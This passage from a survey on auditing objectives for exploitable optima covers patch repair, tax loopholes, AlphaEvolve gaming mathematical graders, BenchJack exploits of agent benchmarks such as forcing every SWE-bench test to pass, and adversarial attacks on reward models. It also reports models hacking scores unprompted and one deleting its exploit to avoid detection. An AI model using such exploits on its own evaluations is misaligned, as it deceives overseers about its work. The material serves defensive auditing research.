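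Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard (2015) examined patches from three repair systems, GenProg, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness*. Many of the plausible patches, meaning those that passed the tests, deleted functionality. If a program crashes on some type of file and the tests check only that it doesn't crash, a patch can pass by removing the code that handles those files. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) summarises the study as showing that an overwhelming majority of the plausible patches were incorrect.

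The tests were only part of the problem. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) cites research showing that some early systems searched ranges of patches that contained very few correct ones. A deletion is a small edit that a system can nearly always make, while the right fix may need code that the system can't write. A narrow search missed the bad outcomes in the clinic, but in program repair it missed many of the good ones, so it could make a test suite look worse than a stronger search would. The paper also lists security holes, memory leaks and the loss of core features among the effects of accepted patches.

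### Loopholes in tax rules

Tax law is a written objective that people are already paid to optimise against, so auditors can check a search against known loopholes. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) translated a selection of corporate and tax laws into logical rules by hand. Their model starts with an American company that owns a patent. The company can create subsidiaries, license the patent to them or transfer it once. It earns fixed revenues in four countries, from $30 million in Ireland to $700 million in the United States, and Bermuda is available as a tax haven. The score is profit after tax, minus the cost of setting up the companies.

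They used a randomised search that favours promising plans, which gave them a varied sample but no proof that any plan was optimal. They then compared the after-tax profits of plans that earn revenue in all four countries. The profits fell into steps. Because these plans do the same business and should earn about the same, each sharp step suggested a different tax scheme. Plans in the most profitable group applied one Dutch tax provision 2.9 times on average, against between 0.1 and 0.6 times in the other groups. A program that learns rules from examples then extracted the common structure, in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses the patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it to the rest. This is the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, which companies used to avoid billions of dollars in tax between about 2000 and 2020.

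Comparing equivalent plans is a good way to find suspicious optima without naming a harm. However, Fratrič and colleagues knew the scheme in advance and encoded the laws it depends on. Their result shows that a search can recover a loophole when the model contains the right rules, but not how often a search would find an unknown one.

They describe translating law into formal rules as the main bottleneck, and this part has improved quickly. *Law And Order* (2026) automatically turned 26 American tax forms into a program of over 10,000 lines, which got all of its held-out test returns right, while the best language model working alone got 66%. *CUTECat* (2024) applies concolic execution to laws already written as programs. This technique runs a program on actual inputs, records the conditions that decided its path, and uses a solver to find inputs that would take a different path. Still, calculating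 the tax on a completed return is easier than modelling everything a company could do before it files one, and finding the Dutch Sandwich requires that modelling.

Other researchers skip the translation and search the text of the law with language models. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) gave two models the goals, background facts and legal texts behind 36 known tax strategies. A tax expert judged 11 of the strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet workable. One of o1-preview's strategies, which appears to be new, uses a shared investment fund to give a taxpayer most of the loss from a pair of opposite bets and other people most of the gain. But a language model, unlike a solver, provides no proof that its scheme works. When the researchers altered the 36 known strategies so that they would definitely fail,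 three newer models still classified between 12 and 20 of them as potentially viable.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, measured how many known loopholes such a search recovers. They rebuilt 32 real regulations as they stood before lawmakers closed a loophole, and trained a model by reinforcement learning to score well in a simulation of each. Without instructions to look for loopholes, the model rediscovered 61% of them, against 54% for best-of-n sampling with the same budget. It missed the rest even though its original training data may have covered some of these cases.

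### Falsification in control engineering

Engineers who design cars or aircraft often have a simulator that is too complicated to encode for a solver, but they can still search it for failures using a method called falsification. They write a requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, and convert it into a margin that is positive when a simulated run meets the requirement and negative when it doesn't. For "the speed always stays below 120 km/h", the margin is the smallest value of 120 minus the speed during the run, so a run that peaks at 112 has a margin of 8 and one that peaks at 123 has a margin of −3. For "the speed eventually exceeds 100", the margin is the largest value of the speed minus 100. If both requirements apply, the overall margin is the smaller of the two. An optimizer then varies inputs such as throttle and brake to make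 the margin as low as possible. Even among safe runs, a lower margin means the run came closer to failing, which helps guide the search. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which uses a 50-second simulation of a car with automatic transmission, explains that the nested minima and maxima, along with the simulator's complexity, generally make the margin non-smooth and non-convex. Small input changes can then have abrupt effects, and an optimizer can get stuck at a local low point, so engineers tend to use heuristic methods that don't need derivatives. A negative margin proves a violation in the simulator, but violations may still exist if the search finds none.

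### What limits a solver's proof

A certificate of optimality applies only to the model given to the solver. In the example with 1,000 taxpayers, the cheapest reform that keeps all the guarantees raises 7.5% more revenue than the current system if nobody changes their behaviour. If people instead report 0.25% less income for every 1% reduction in the share of an extra euro they keep, the cheapest reform raises 4.9% less than the current system. The mathematics is sound in both cases, so choosing between the two assumptions requires evidence about how taxpayers behave.

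The next obstacle is running time. Four patients can be ordered in 24 ways, ten in about 3.6 million, and twenty in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Solvers discard huge numbers of these orders at once, but problems that mix yes-or-no choices with numerical ones are NP-hard, so no known method avoids a steep growth in running time in the worst case. The number of linked decisions usually matters more than the amount of data. The Dutch model has a few dozen tax rates to choose, and adding taxpayers adds constraints but no decisions. Running time is still hard to predict. Verhagen and colleagues tried six caps on the tax rate; five took minutes to solve, and the sixth took 38 minutes.

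Neural scoring rules are much harder to encode. A common type of artificial neuron outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so an exact encoding needs a yes-or-no variable for each neuron. A hundred such neurons have about 10³⁰ combinations of on and off, and a reward model built on a language model has far more. Such a reward model also multiplies variables together, and solvers work best on linear arithmetic. Exact methods can handle small networks, but no solver can prove which text a large reward model scores highest. An auditor has to search a large model with sampling, gradients or training instead, which can't prove that the best text found is the optimum.

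## Evolutionary and language-model search against programmatic graders

Many graders are programs that nobody could realistically translate into a solver's constraints. A grader for coding tasks may start a virtual machine, install software, apply an agent's changes and run hundreds of tests. An auditor can still run the grader on any candidate and read the score, and some search methods need only that score. They generate candidates, run the grader, keep the best ones, vary them and repeat.

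The simplest evolutionary search makes random variations (mutations). Suppose the clinic's search starts with the schedule that treats all four patients, shortest first, for an average wait of 25 minutes. Each mutation adds or drops one patient at random. Each of the first three drops lowers the average, whichever patient is dropped, so three successful mutations lead to the schedule with one patient and no waiting, even though the search uses no information about how the score is calculated.

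This works because every step towards the degenerate optimum improves the score. Other exploits give no partial credit. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one for SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs that AI agents have to fix. The agent adds a nine-line file that the testing program loads automatically, and the file changes every test result to a pass. Random edits would almost never produce those nine lines, and half the file would probably score no better than no file. A language model that reads the grader's code can identify which files the grader accepts without checking and write the whole exploit at once.

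Random mutation has still found many exploits. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers. In one, a program that was supposed to gently brake landing aircraft instead applied a force so large that it overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and registered as zero, which earned a perfect score for a landing that would have killed the pilot. Simulated creatures meant to evolve walking grew tall and fell over instead, because falling counted as speed. A program playing a version of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board won by choosing squares so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.

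### What AlphaEvolve exploited in mathematical graders

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, replaces random mutation with a language model. It keeps a population of programs, shows some of the better ones to the model, and asks for improved versions. A separate evaluator, usually written by the user, runs and scores each new program. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives a simple example in which the program proposes the centres of some circles. The evaluator rejects malformed outputs and returns the radius, and AlphaEvolve keeps rewriting the program to increase that radius. The same loop works for almost any problem, but people still have to design a score that reflects the mathematics they care about.

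Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, mostly using it to evolve programs that search for a solution instead of programs that state one directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best solution it could, so one slow call to the language model could lead to millions of quick trials. An auditor who reports only the number of model calls may therefore greatly understate how many candidates the search tried.

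The language model could also use details of the grader. One test problem was to stack blocks so that they extend as far as possible over the edge of a table. The scoring program allowed a small tolerance for rounding errors. AlphaEvolve's solution used the correct formula and then moved the blocks back by exactly twice that tolerance, which kept the stack just inside the limit. This solution was legitimate, but a model that can fit its answer so precisely to a grader's limits can also exploit the grader's mistakes.

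Georgiev and colleagues observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. The clearest case was the first problem they tried, where the score depended on integrals, which are areas under curves. Computers often estimate such an area from the curve's height at a limited number of points. Suppose a grader averages the height at ten evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. A curve that is 100 high within 0.001 of each point, and zero elsewhere, has an area of 2, but the grader's estimate is 100. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always eventually found a highly irregular one that exploited the numerical method and got an impossibly high score.

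The researchers could tell this score was impossible because mathematicians had already proved an upper limit of 0.411. Few graders come with such a limit. If they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions that are constant on intervals of a fixed width. They had not done so, but this restriction had worked on similar problems. The integrals of these functions are easy to compute exactly, so the score would equal the quantity it is supposed to measure.

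Other loopholes came from similar shortcuts. A grader that should check that a function is never negative may check only some points, which leaves the function free to dip below zero between them. Some graders also asked a cheap language model for a judgement, and the search exploited its unreliable answers. Georgiev and colleagues used several kinds of stricter check:

- For one problem about where a function changes sign, they compared a fast grader that used ordinary rounded numbers with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. For a related problem about packing spheres, they had to use extra digits and exact fractions.
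- For a problem about fitting spheres around a central one, they accepted tiny overlaps only when they were small enough to prove that a nearby arrangement had none.
- For a problem about overlapping triangles, they calculated the area with a geometry library and checked it separately by sampling many points. A solution that exploits an error in one method is less likely to fool both.

Exact arithmetic doesn't help when the grader tests the wrong cases. In one experiment, the goal was a construction that works well for arbitrarily large numbers, but the grader could test only up to a finite size. AlphaEvolve appeared to beat the best known growth rate slightly at numbers around a billion, but Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from features that become negligible at larger numbers.

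A surprising score can also be correct. Mathematicians once used AlphaEvolve to try to confirm their description of which values satisfy an inequality about polynomials, and it found that more values were possible. They had overlooked the effect of a condition in the problem. The result led them to propose two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

How well this search worked depended heavily on the model and the instructions. On one simple problem, many runs with a cheap model beat the best published result for a few dollars, but the same model failed to find the most elaborate constructions for a harder problem. In another test, AlphaEvolve found only mediocre constructions until the researchers told it that a much better size was possible. It then found constructions of that size. An auditor may likewise search more effectively by telling the model that an exploit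 probably exists.

### BenchJack's attack on agent benchmarks

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to search for loopholes deliberately, whereas the mathematicians found them while looking for real solutions. BenchJack audits agent benchmarks, sets of tasks that developers use to compare AI agents. It instructs a coding agent (a language model that can read files and write and run programs) to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The coding agent in their audit was Anthropic's Claude Code. The instruction to avoid doing the tasks makes the results easier to interpret, because a high score from an exploit that never attempts the work is degenerate by design.

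Wang and colleagues reviewed past incidents and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes:

| Flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent shares an environment with the evaluator and can interfere with it |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers |
| Remote code execution | The evaluator runs text from the agent as code |
| Prompt injection | The agent's answer contains instructions that sway a language-model judge |
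| Weak string matching | An answer passes because it contains the right word somewhere |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The scoring program skips a check or treats an error as a pass |
| Trusting untrusted output | The evaluator accepts results that the agent could have written |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require |

The audit has three main stages. First, BenchJack maps how the benchmark works by finding the scoring code, listing the tasks, and marking the trust boundaries, where data under the agent's control reaches the evaluator. Next, it checks for each of the eight flaws and records each one's location, severity, and affected tasks. Conventional tools that scan code for dangerous patterns help with these two stages but miss many logic errors.

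In the third stage, BenchJack writes an exploit and runs it. The exploit has to start the benchmark in the official way and use an ordinary agent. It can't change the benchmark beforehand, and it may rely only on information and actions that a model would have during a real test. BenchJack then checks the exploit against these rules and records which tasks the exploit passed. Running the exploit matters because a reported flaw may be a false alarm or impossible to use, while its score is easy to check.

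Wang and colleagues audited ten benchmarks with 8,614 tasks in total:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Tasks | Main flaw | Tasks passed by the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 500 | Untrusted output | At least 90% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software engineering | 731 | Isolation, untrusted output | At least 90% |
| FrontierSWE | Software engineering | 17 | Isolation, untrusted output | 17 |
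| MLE-bench | Machine learning | 75 | Available answers, logic gaps | 74 |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 88 | Isolation | At least 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 89 | Isolation | At least 90% |
| OSWorld | Desktop computing | 369 | Untrusted output | 369 |
| WebArena | Web browsing | 812 | Available answers, string matching | At least 90% |
| NetArena | Computer networks | 5,030 | Code execution | 5,000 |
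| AgentBench | Mixed | 903 | Code execution | 300 |

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws. Most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and the benchmark-wide flaws produced nearly all of the high scores. Isolation failures were less common than some other flaws, but a single one could often compromise a whole benchmark. AgentBench did better because the exploit worked on only one of its several task types, which use different graders.

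Some of these scores may overstate what a model under test could do. MLE-bench splits public datasets into training and test parts in a predictable way, so anyone with the original data can reconstruct the hidden answers. The exploit downloads that data, although BenchJack instructs the agent not to download files to cheat. In a WebArena exploit, the program that replaced the agent's language model also supplied the judge's answers, which a model under test normally couldn't arrange. The searcher in an audit can thus score highly within the rules in ways the auditor didn't intend, so a person should read the exploits even when a language model has already checked them. Both benchmarks are still flawed, since MLE-bench's answers can be reconstructed and WebArena's text matching is loose.

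### Patching and attacking again

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark, using the working exploit and the list of flaws. After one round of repairs, the original exploits passed almost no tasks. But when BenchJack audited the repaired benchmarks from scratch, only four of the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable. Testing only the old exploits would have made nearly all the repairs appear to work.

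The four successful repairs were on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to these benchmarks' original designs, which had features such as strong separation between agent and evaluator, deterministic scoring and strict output parsing. Where the agent and evaluator ran in the same process, a patch could block one route, but the agent could still interfere with the evaluator in another way, and only a redesign would prevent this.

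They repeated the cycle of repair and attack three times on these four benchmarks. The share of exploitable tasks fell in each round, reaching zero on WebArena and OSWorld and ending below 10% on the other two. Part of this success comes from the choice of benchmarks, since one repair had already worked well on all four. AgentBench also started with only a third of its tasks exploitable. Claude Code both attacked and repaired the benchmarks, so the zeros mean that it found no more exploits, though a stronger attacker might.

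Designers can avoid many of the flaws without search. Wang and colleagues provide a 30-item checklist, which includes running the evaluator outside the agent's environment. One of the easiest checks is to run an agent that gives an empty response to every task. If it scores above zero on any task, the scoring logic has a gap. The same test would have exposed a grader that accepts an empty list as a sorted one.

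### Prompts that describe the exploit

BenchJack's exploits are programs that an auditor can read. Exploits found by reinforcement learning are usually much harder to inspect, because the model stores what it learned in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Prompt optimization keeps the weights fixed and searches for better instructions. In GEPA, a prompt optimization method, a model attempts many tasks under initial instructions, and a reward function scores the attempts. A second model reads the attempts and scores, then proposes new instructions. GEPA repeats this process and keeps the instructions that earn the most reward. If the reward function favours an exploit, those instructions will often describe it in plain English.

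Researchers compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on three tasks whose reward functions they had designed to be exploitable. The first task used multiple-choice questions, half of which included a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint. In the second, simulated users described false or speculative beliefs, and the reward favoured agreeing with users who trusted AI uncritically and correcting the sceptical ones. In the third, a model built chains of linked words and criticised its own work, and false confidence in the criticism could sway the grader that read it.

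The optimized instructions described the exploit in a clear majority of the cases where they led to frequent exploitation. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit the rewards at similar rates mentioned the exploit less consistently in their written reasoning. For the simulated users, one set of optimized instructions directed the model to look for signs of trust or scepticism in the user's history, then validate or debunk the belief accordingly. The trained models very rarely mentioned this distinction. An auditor could learn the reward function's flaw from the instructions instead of inferring it from thousands of conversations.

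The researchers also removed only the exploitative parts of the instructions. The proxy reward generally fell, while the true reward rose and exploitation became less common. This suggests that the instructions described the behaviour and also identified at least part of its cause.

The choice of exploits favoured prompt optimization in the comparison, because a model can carry them out without writing any reasoning. Hacking a coding task usually takes planning, so it is more likely to appear in a model's reasoning. Prompt optimization was also the weaker search, and never reached reinforcement learning's reward on two of the three tasks. Showing GEPA examples from a trained model narrowed the gap. An auditor who already has such a model could use this method to find out what it learned.

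Readable instructions can still leave out the exploit. If the model already exploits the reward without being told to, adding an instruction to do so has no benefit to the search. Instructions can also produce the behaviour indirectly. Telling the model to use words like "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make it validate users' delusions, even after the explicit instruction to do so was gone. Other prompt optimization methods can produce effective prompts that are apparently random text and don't reveal the exploit.

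### Hazards of running a strong search

A random search over the clinic's schedules only changes numbers in a table, but a coding agent that searches for exploits runs programs, some of which attack real software. In AgentBench, the flaw that let the agent change its score also gave it a way to control the computer running the benchmark. The exploit only changed the score, but Wang and colleagues note that one more command would have taken over the machine.

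The benchmark's own defences can't safely contain such a search, because the search looks for ways to break them. In OSWorld, the agent works inside a virtual machine, but the exploit makes the grader, which runs outside that machine, execute the agent's code. Wang and colleagues ran the audits on a separate, isolated machine. Records of the search should also be out of the agent's reach. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report about a model that deleted its exploit after running it, to avoid detection.

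These precautions also matter when nobody has asked the agent to look for exploits. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the scoring unprompted in more than 30% of evaluation runs.

Strict isolation makes a search safer but limits what the search can find. The MLE-bench exploit needed the original public data, so a search without internet access would have missed it. An auditor can reduce this limitation by giving the isolated agent copies of the public material that a deployed agent could reach.

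## Adversarial search against learned reward models

An auditor has to find a reward model's high-scoring bad outputs by experiment. The model scores outputs using billions of learned weights, so the auditor can't notice a missing check by reading source code, as a coding agent can with a grader written in code.

### Why a reward model has errors to find

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons. Each comparison contains a prompt x, a response y₊ that people preferred, and a response y₋ that they rejected. Training adjusts the reward model R to make this quantity small on average:

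−log σ( R(x, y₊) − R(x, y₋) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, and it is computed only for responses in the dataset.

A reward model can score far more texts than its training data covers, so training checks almost none of its scores. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) trained a reward model on 42,537 comparisons from Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens.

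The clinic shows what can go wrong. Suppose its managers compare pairs of schedules, and every schedule they see treats all four patients. A developer then fits the score

−(average wait) + c × (number of patients treated).

The second term is 4c for both schedules in every comparison, so it cancels, and any value of c fits the data equally well. But the best schedule treats everybody if c is 20 and one patient if c is 0.

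Real reward models also disagree with each other on text unlike their training data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained two reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and used a third model to judge quality. On ordinary responses, the size of the two models' disagreement was almost uncorrelated with quality (−0.05). On responses from an attack designed to find unfamiliar text, the correlation was −0.70, so the responses the models disagreed on most were generally the worst.

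Some errors affect ordinary text. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five high-quality reward models and found that biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on these problems. It also found new biases related to the styles of particular models and the order of answers.

### The problem the searches share

For a given prompt x, the auditor wants a response y that solves

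maximise R(x, y) − β·D(y), subject to V(x, y) ≤ v.

V stands in for the intended value. The constraint keeps the response bad, because otherwise the search could raise the score by finding a better answer. D measures how far the response is from ordinary text or from a reference model's outputs, and β sets the weight on that distance. The search can return gibberish when β is zero, but a large β leads it to fluent failures.

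Most methods solve only an approximation of this problem. Some have no explicit V and instead generate candidates that are almost certain to be bad. Some methods need access to the reward model's weights, while others need only its scores.

### Gradient search over embeddings and tokens

An auditor who has the weights can calculate how a small change in each input number would change the score. These rates of change make up the gradient, and following it usually raises the score much faster than trying changes at random.

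*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) applied this to process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a mathematical problem. It tested two models from the Skywork family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, and one from the Qwen family with 7 billion. The Skywork models estimate the chance of success after each step, so a solution's reward is the score of its last step. The Qwen model looks for the first error, so a solution's reward is its lowest step score.

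The attack starts with solutions that contain flawed reasoning and adds material to raise their reward. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. Tiwari and colleagues first added a single embedding and let the search change its numbers freely. One such embedding substantially raised the small Skywork model's average reward for a whole batch of flawed solutions. However, a freely chosen embedding generally matches no token in the vocabulary, so no written text can contain it. This result shows an error in the network's scoring function, but not that any policy could exploit it.

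They therefore ran a second search for real tokens. Each added position holds a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the search adjusts these probabilities. It also pays a penalty for entropy, which is 0.69 for a position split evenly between two tokens and zero for a position that has settled on one. The weight of the penalty grew a thousandfold over 1,000 steps, so the search could explore mixtures early and had to commit to actual tokens by the end. It reached these rewards:

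| Added tokens | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.237 | 0.287 | 0.658 |
| 1 | 0.289 | 0.222 | 0.355 |
| 50 | 0.576 | 0.352 | 0.354 |
| 100 | 0.954 | 0.346 | 0.437 |

The 100 tokens for the small Skywork model were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". They also worked on problems from a later year's competition, raising the average reward of flawed solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. Each of the two sets had only eight solutions.

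Adding tokens only lowered the Qwen model's reward, though training with reinforcement learning later produced a way to get full reward from it. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the model's use of the lowest step score protects it, because raising one step's score lowers another's. The search may also just have been poor, since it ended below its starting point.

### Training a policy to attack

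Reinforcement learning needs only the reward model's scores, not its gradients. The difficulty is making sure that the language model in training, called the policy, earns those scores with bad responses and not good ones. Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, uses a second reward model for this. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the second model's, the attacking policy earns

R₁ − λR₂ when R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise.

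T is the target's average score for an ordinary model's responses to the prompt. C is large enough that a response below the threshold always earns less than one above it.

The weight λ has to be well above 1. Suppose the target scores response A at 6 and the second model scores it at 2, while response B gets 0.5 and −3. With λ = 1, the search objective is 4 for A and 3.5 for B, so the search favours a response that both models rate favourably. With λ = 10, the objective is −14 for A and 30.5 for B, so the search favours B. Bukharin and colleagues used values between 8 and 12. In a test with a simulated standard of quality, 93% of attacks met a strict definition of success. This fell to 16% with equal weights and to zero without the threshold T.

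Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models, starting from an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An attack succeeded if the target scored the attacking response above an alternative that the judges considered better. Four people judged 50 examples from each method without knowing which method had produced them. For comparison, the researchers also trained a policy on the target's score alone, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

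| Target | Adv-RM attacks that succeeded | Ordinary over-optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 18% |

The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the Nemotron 70B model to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the Nemotron 340B model to responses without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other models, and attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other.

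The choice of judge greatly affected the results. For the 70B target, a large Llama model counted only 24% of the attacks as successes, while the human judges counted 83%. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial examples may fool language-model judges too. Adv-RM's own check can also miss a bad response if both reward models score it highly.

#### Searching outside natural language

A policy that starts as a language model has a strong tendency to write language, so Adv-RM mostly searches readable text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduced TOMPA, which starts the search from gibberish instead. The policy writes a normal response, and a fixed mapping replaces each token with another before the reward model scores the result. One version shuffles the whole vocabulary. Another takes the token numbers from a Qwen model and looks them up in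 Llama's vocabulary, where they stand for different text fragments.

The training algorithm generates eight responses to each prompt, scores their scrambled versions, and makes the policy more likely to write the responses whose scrambled versions score above the group's average. It uses no second reward model and no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The scrambling uses the same mapping throughout training, so the policy gradually learns which of its tokens turn into high-scoring gibberish.

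The target was an 8-billion-weight Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Zhang and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested on 100 others, with eight responses to each:

| Responses | Average reward | Scored above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's reference answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Shuffled vocabulary, before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
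| Shuffled vocabulary, after training | +43.78 | 100% |
| Qwen tokens read as Llama's, after training | +33.64 | 97.6% |

When the prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the winning response repeated programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. The attack also worked on a Qwen-based reward model, where the two mappings outscored the reference answers 93% and 98% of the time. Random tokens score badly, so the high scores come from particular patterns that the search had to find, rather than from unfamiliar text in general.

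The exploit also depended on response length. When Zhang and colleagues truncated responses from the Qwen-to-Llama version, the first 1,792 tokens averaged about +7, far below GPT-5's answers, while the full 2,048 tokens averaged over +30. A spot check of shorter excerpts would have missed the exploit, although training on shorter responses might have found a different one.

### Decoding guided by the reward model

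Pathmanathan and Huang look for reward model failures on fluent text. Their method, REFORM, uses the reward model to choose each word as a language model writes, rather than training a policy to attack the reward model.

To find bad responses with high scores, they start with a language model π trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write what people rejected. At each position, the search takes the k most likely next tokens and picks the one that maximises

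R(x, text so far + token) + α log π(token).

Suppose one token has a reward of 2.0 and probability 0.2, while another has a reward of 1.5 and probability 0.5. With α = 1, their totals are 0.39 and 0.81, so the search picks the more likely token. With α = 0.1, the totals are 1.84 and 1.43, so it picks the token with the higher reward. The limit to k tokens and the α term keep the text readable. The reward model was trained on complete responses, so its score for an unfinished one only roughly predicts the final score.

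A response counts as a failure if it still clearly belongs to the rejected kind but scores higher than the response that people preferred. The method can also run in reverse, steering a well-behaved model towards good responses that get low scores. Pathmanathan and Huang tested both directions on the Helpful–Harmless data and on BeaverTails, another safety dataset, and used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check that the responses were of the right kind.

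REFORM was better at finding good responses that the reward model scored low than random edits or prompts that asked a language model to change chosen attributes. It did only about as well as these simpler methods at finding bad responses that scored high, which matter more when looking for degenerate optima.

### Searching over descriptions of biases

All these methods return examples, and someone still has to work out what the examples have in common. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, instead search over descriptions such as "contains extra spacing between words". Their search needs only the reward model's scores.

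To test a description A, a language model rewrites responses to add the feature A describes, changing as little else as possible. R(A) is the average change in reward, and J(A) is how often a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature. The search looks for descriptions with R(A) above zero and J(A) below one half, which are features that raise the reward but make responses worse according to the judge.

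The search begins by sampling responses from six open models. A language model is shown several responses to the same prompt, sorted by reward, and proposes features that might explain the order, producing 64 descriptions. The search tests these, keeps the 16 with the best combinations of high R and low J, generates four variations of each, and repeats. The final descriptions must then pass on new prompts, with rewrites from three different models, in case one rewriter's habits caused the effect.

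Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy ran this on the same top-ranked Skywork model that TOMPA attacked, for 20 topics. They found 17 candidate biases from 7 topics, of which 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge on a final test. One bias raised the reward for answers about wrongdoing that describe the mistakes that get people caught. Another raised it for made-up quotations from officials. In a follow-up, they added plausible invented details to answers about fictitious events. This raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, though the judge preferred those versions only 16% of the time. A few of the biases are less obviously bad, such as favoring advice that a distressed believer in a conspiracy theory see a mental health professional.

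The strangest find was that putting three spaces between words raised the reward on questions about politics. It started with a single typo in a sampled response:

| Round | Description | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

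The reward model penalised the first two features, so a search that kept only the highest-scoring descriptions could easily have dropped them and therefore missed the spacing bias.

Biases can also depend on the topic, so an audit that averages over all prompts can miss them. Turning text into lists raised the reward by only 0.02 points across a broad mixture of prompts, but by 2.30 points for how-to questions.

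#### Evolution, best-of-n and planted biases

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy compared three search methods, each using 320 descriptions. One used five rounds with four variations of each survivor, another used three rounds with eight, and the third was best-of-n, which tested all 320 at once. The five-round search did best and best-of-n did worst, judging by the number, strength and variety of the biases that passed. But they ran each method only once, and only six topics produced results, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

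To find out what the search might miss, they planted biases towards three features: opening with a word like "Sure", using section headings, and using lists. For each feature, they made two copies of one reward model, added a bonus for the feature to one and a penalty to the other, and added random noise to both. They then tested whether the first step, which proposes descriptions from samples, would name the planted feature.

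Detection often succeeded even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. The proportion of responses with the feature mattered more. Detection was best when a fair number of responses had the feature and a fair number didn't, and it fell when nearly all or nearly none had it. Each condition had only ten trials, so even ten successes out of ten would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 72%.

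The planted features were all common, and the test covered only the first step. None of the sampled responses that the researchers checked had triple spacing, so only later variations could have led to it. The test therefore supports their claim that the search probably hasn't missed any obvious and widespread bias, but it doesn't measure how many rare biases remain.

Two related methods also use explanations. *BiasScope* (2026) targets language models that act as judges. It adds known biases to the test data, collects the judge's explanations for its mistakes, and has another model infer new biases from those explanations. *RewardExplainer* (2026) derived six likely biases from just 50 pairs of responses, including biases towards needless elaboration, prestigious language and numerical statements of uncertainty.

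### How the methods compare

| Method | Access to the target | What it searches | What keeps outputs bad | Typical finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Weights | Vectors or tokens added to a solution | The solution is already flawed | Strings of connecting words |
| Reinforcement learning (Adv-RM) | Scores | Responses from a trained policy | A second reward model scores them low | Repeated prompts, missing punctuation |
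| Reinforcement learning (TOMPA) | Scores | Scrambled responses from a trained policy | Scrambling destroys the meaning | Multilingual gibberish |
| Guided decoding (REFORM) | Scores for unfinished text | Likely next tokens | The writer learned reversed preferences | Fluent bad responses |
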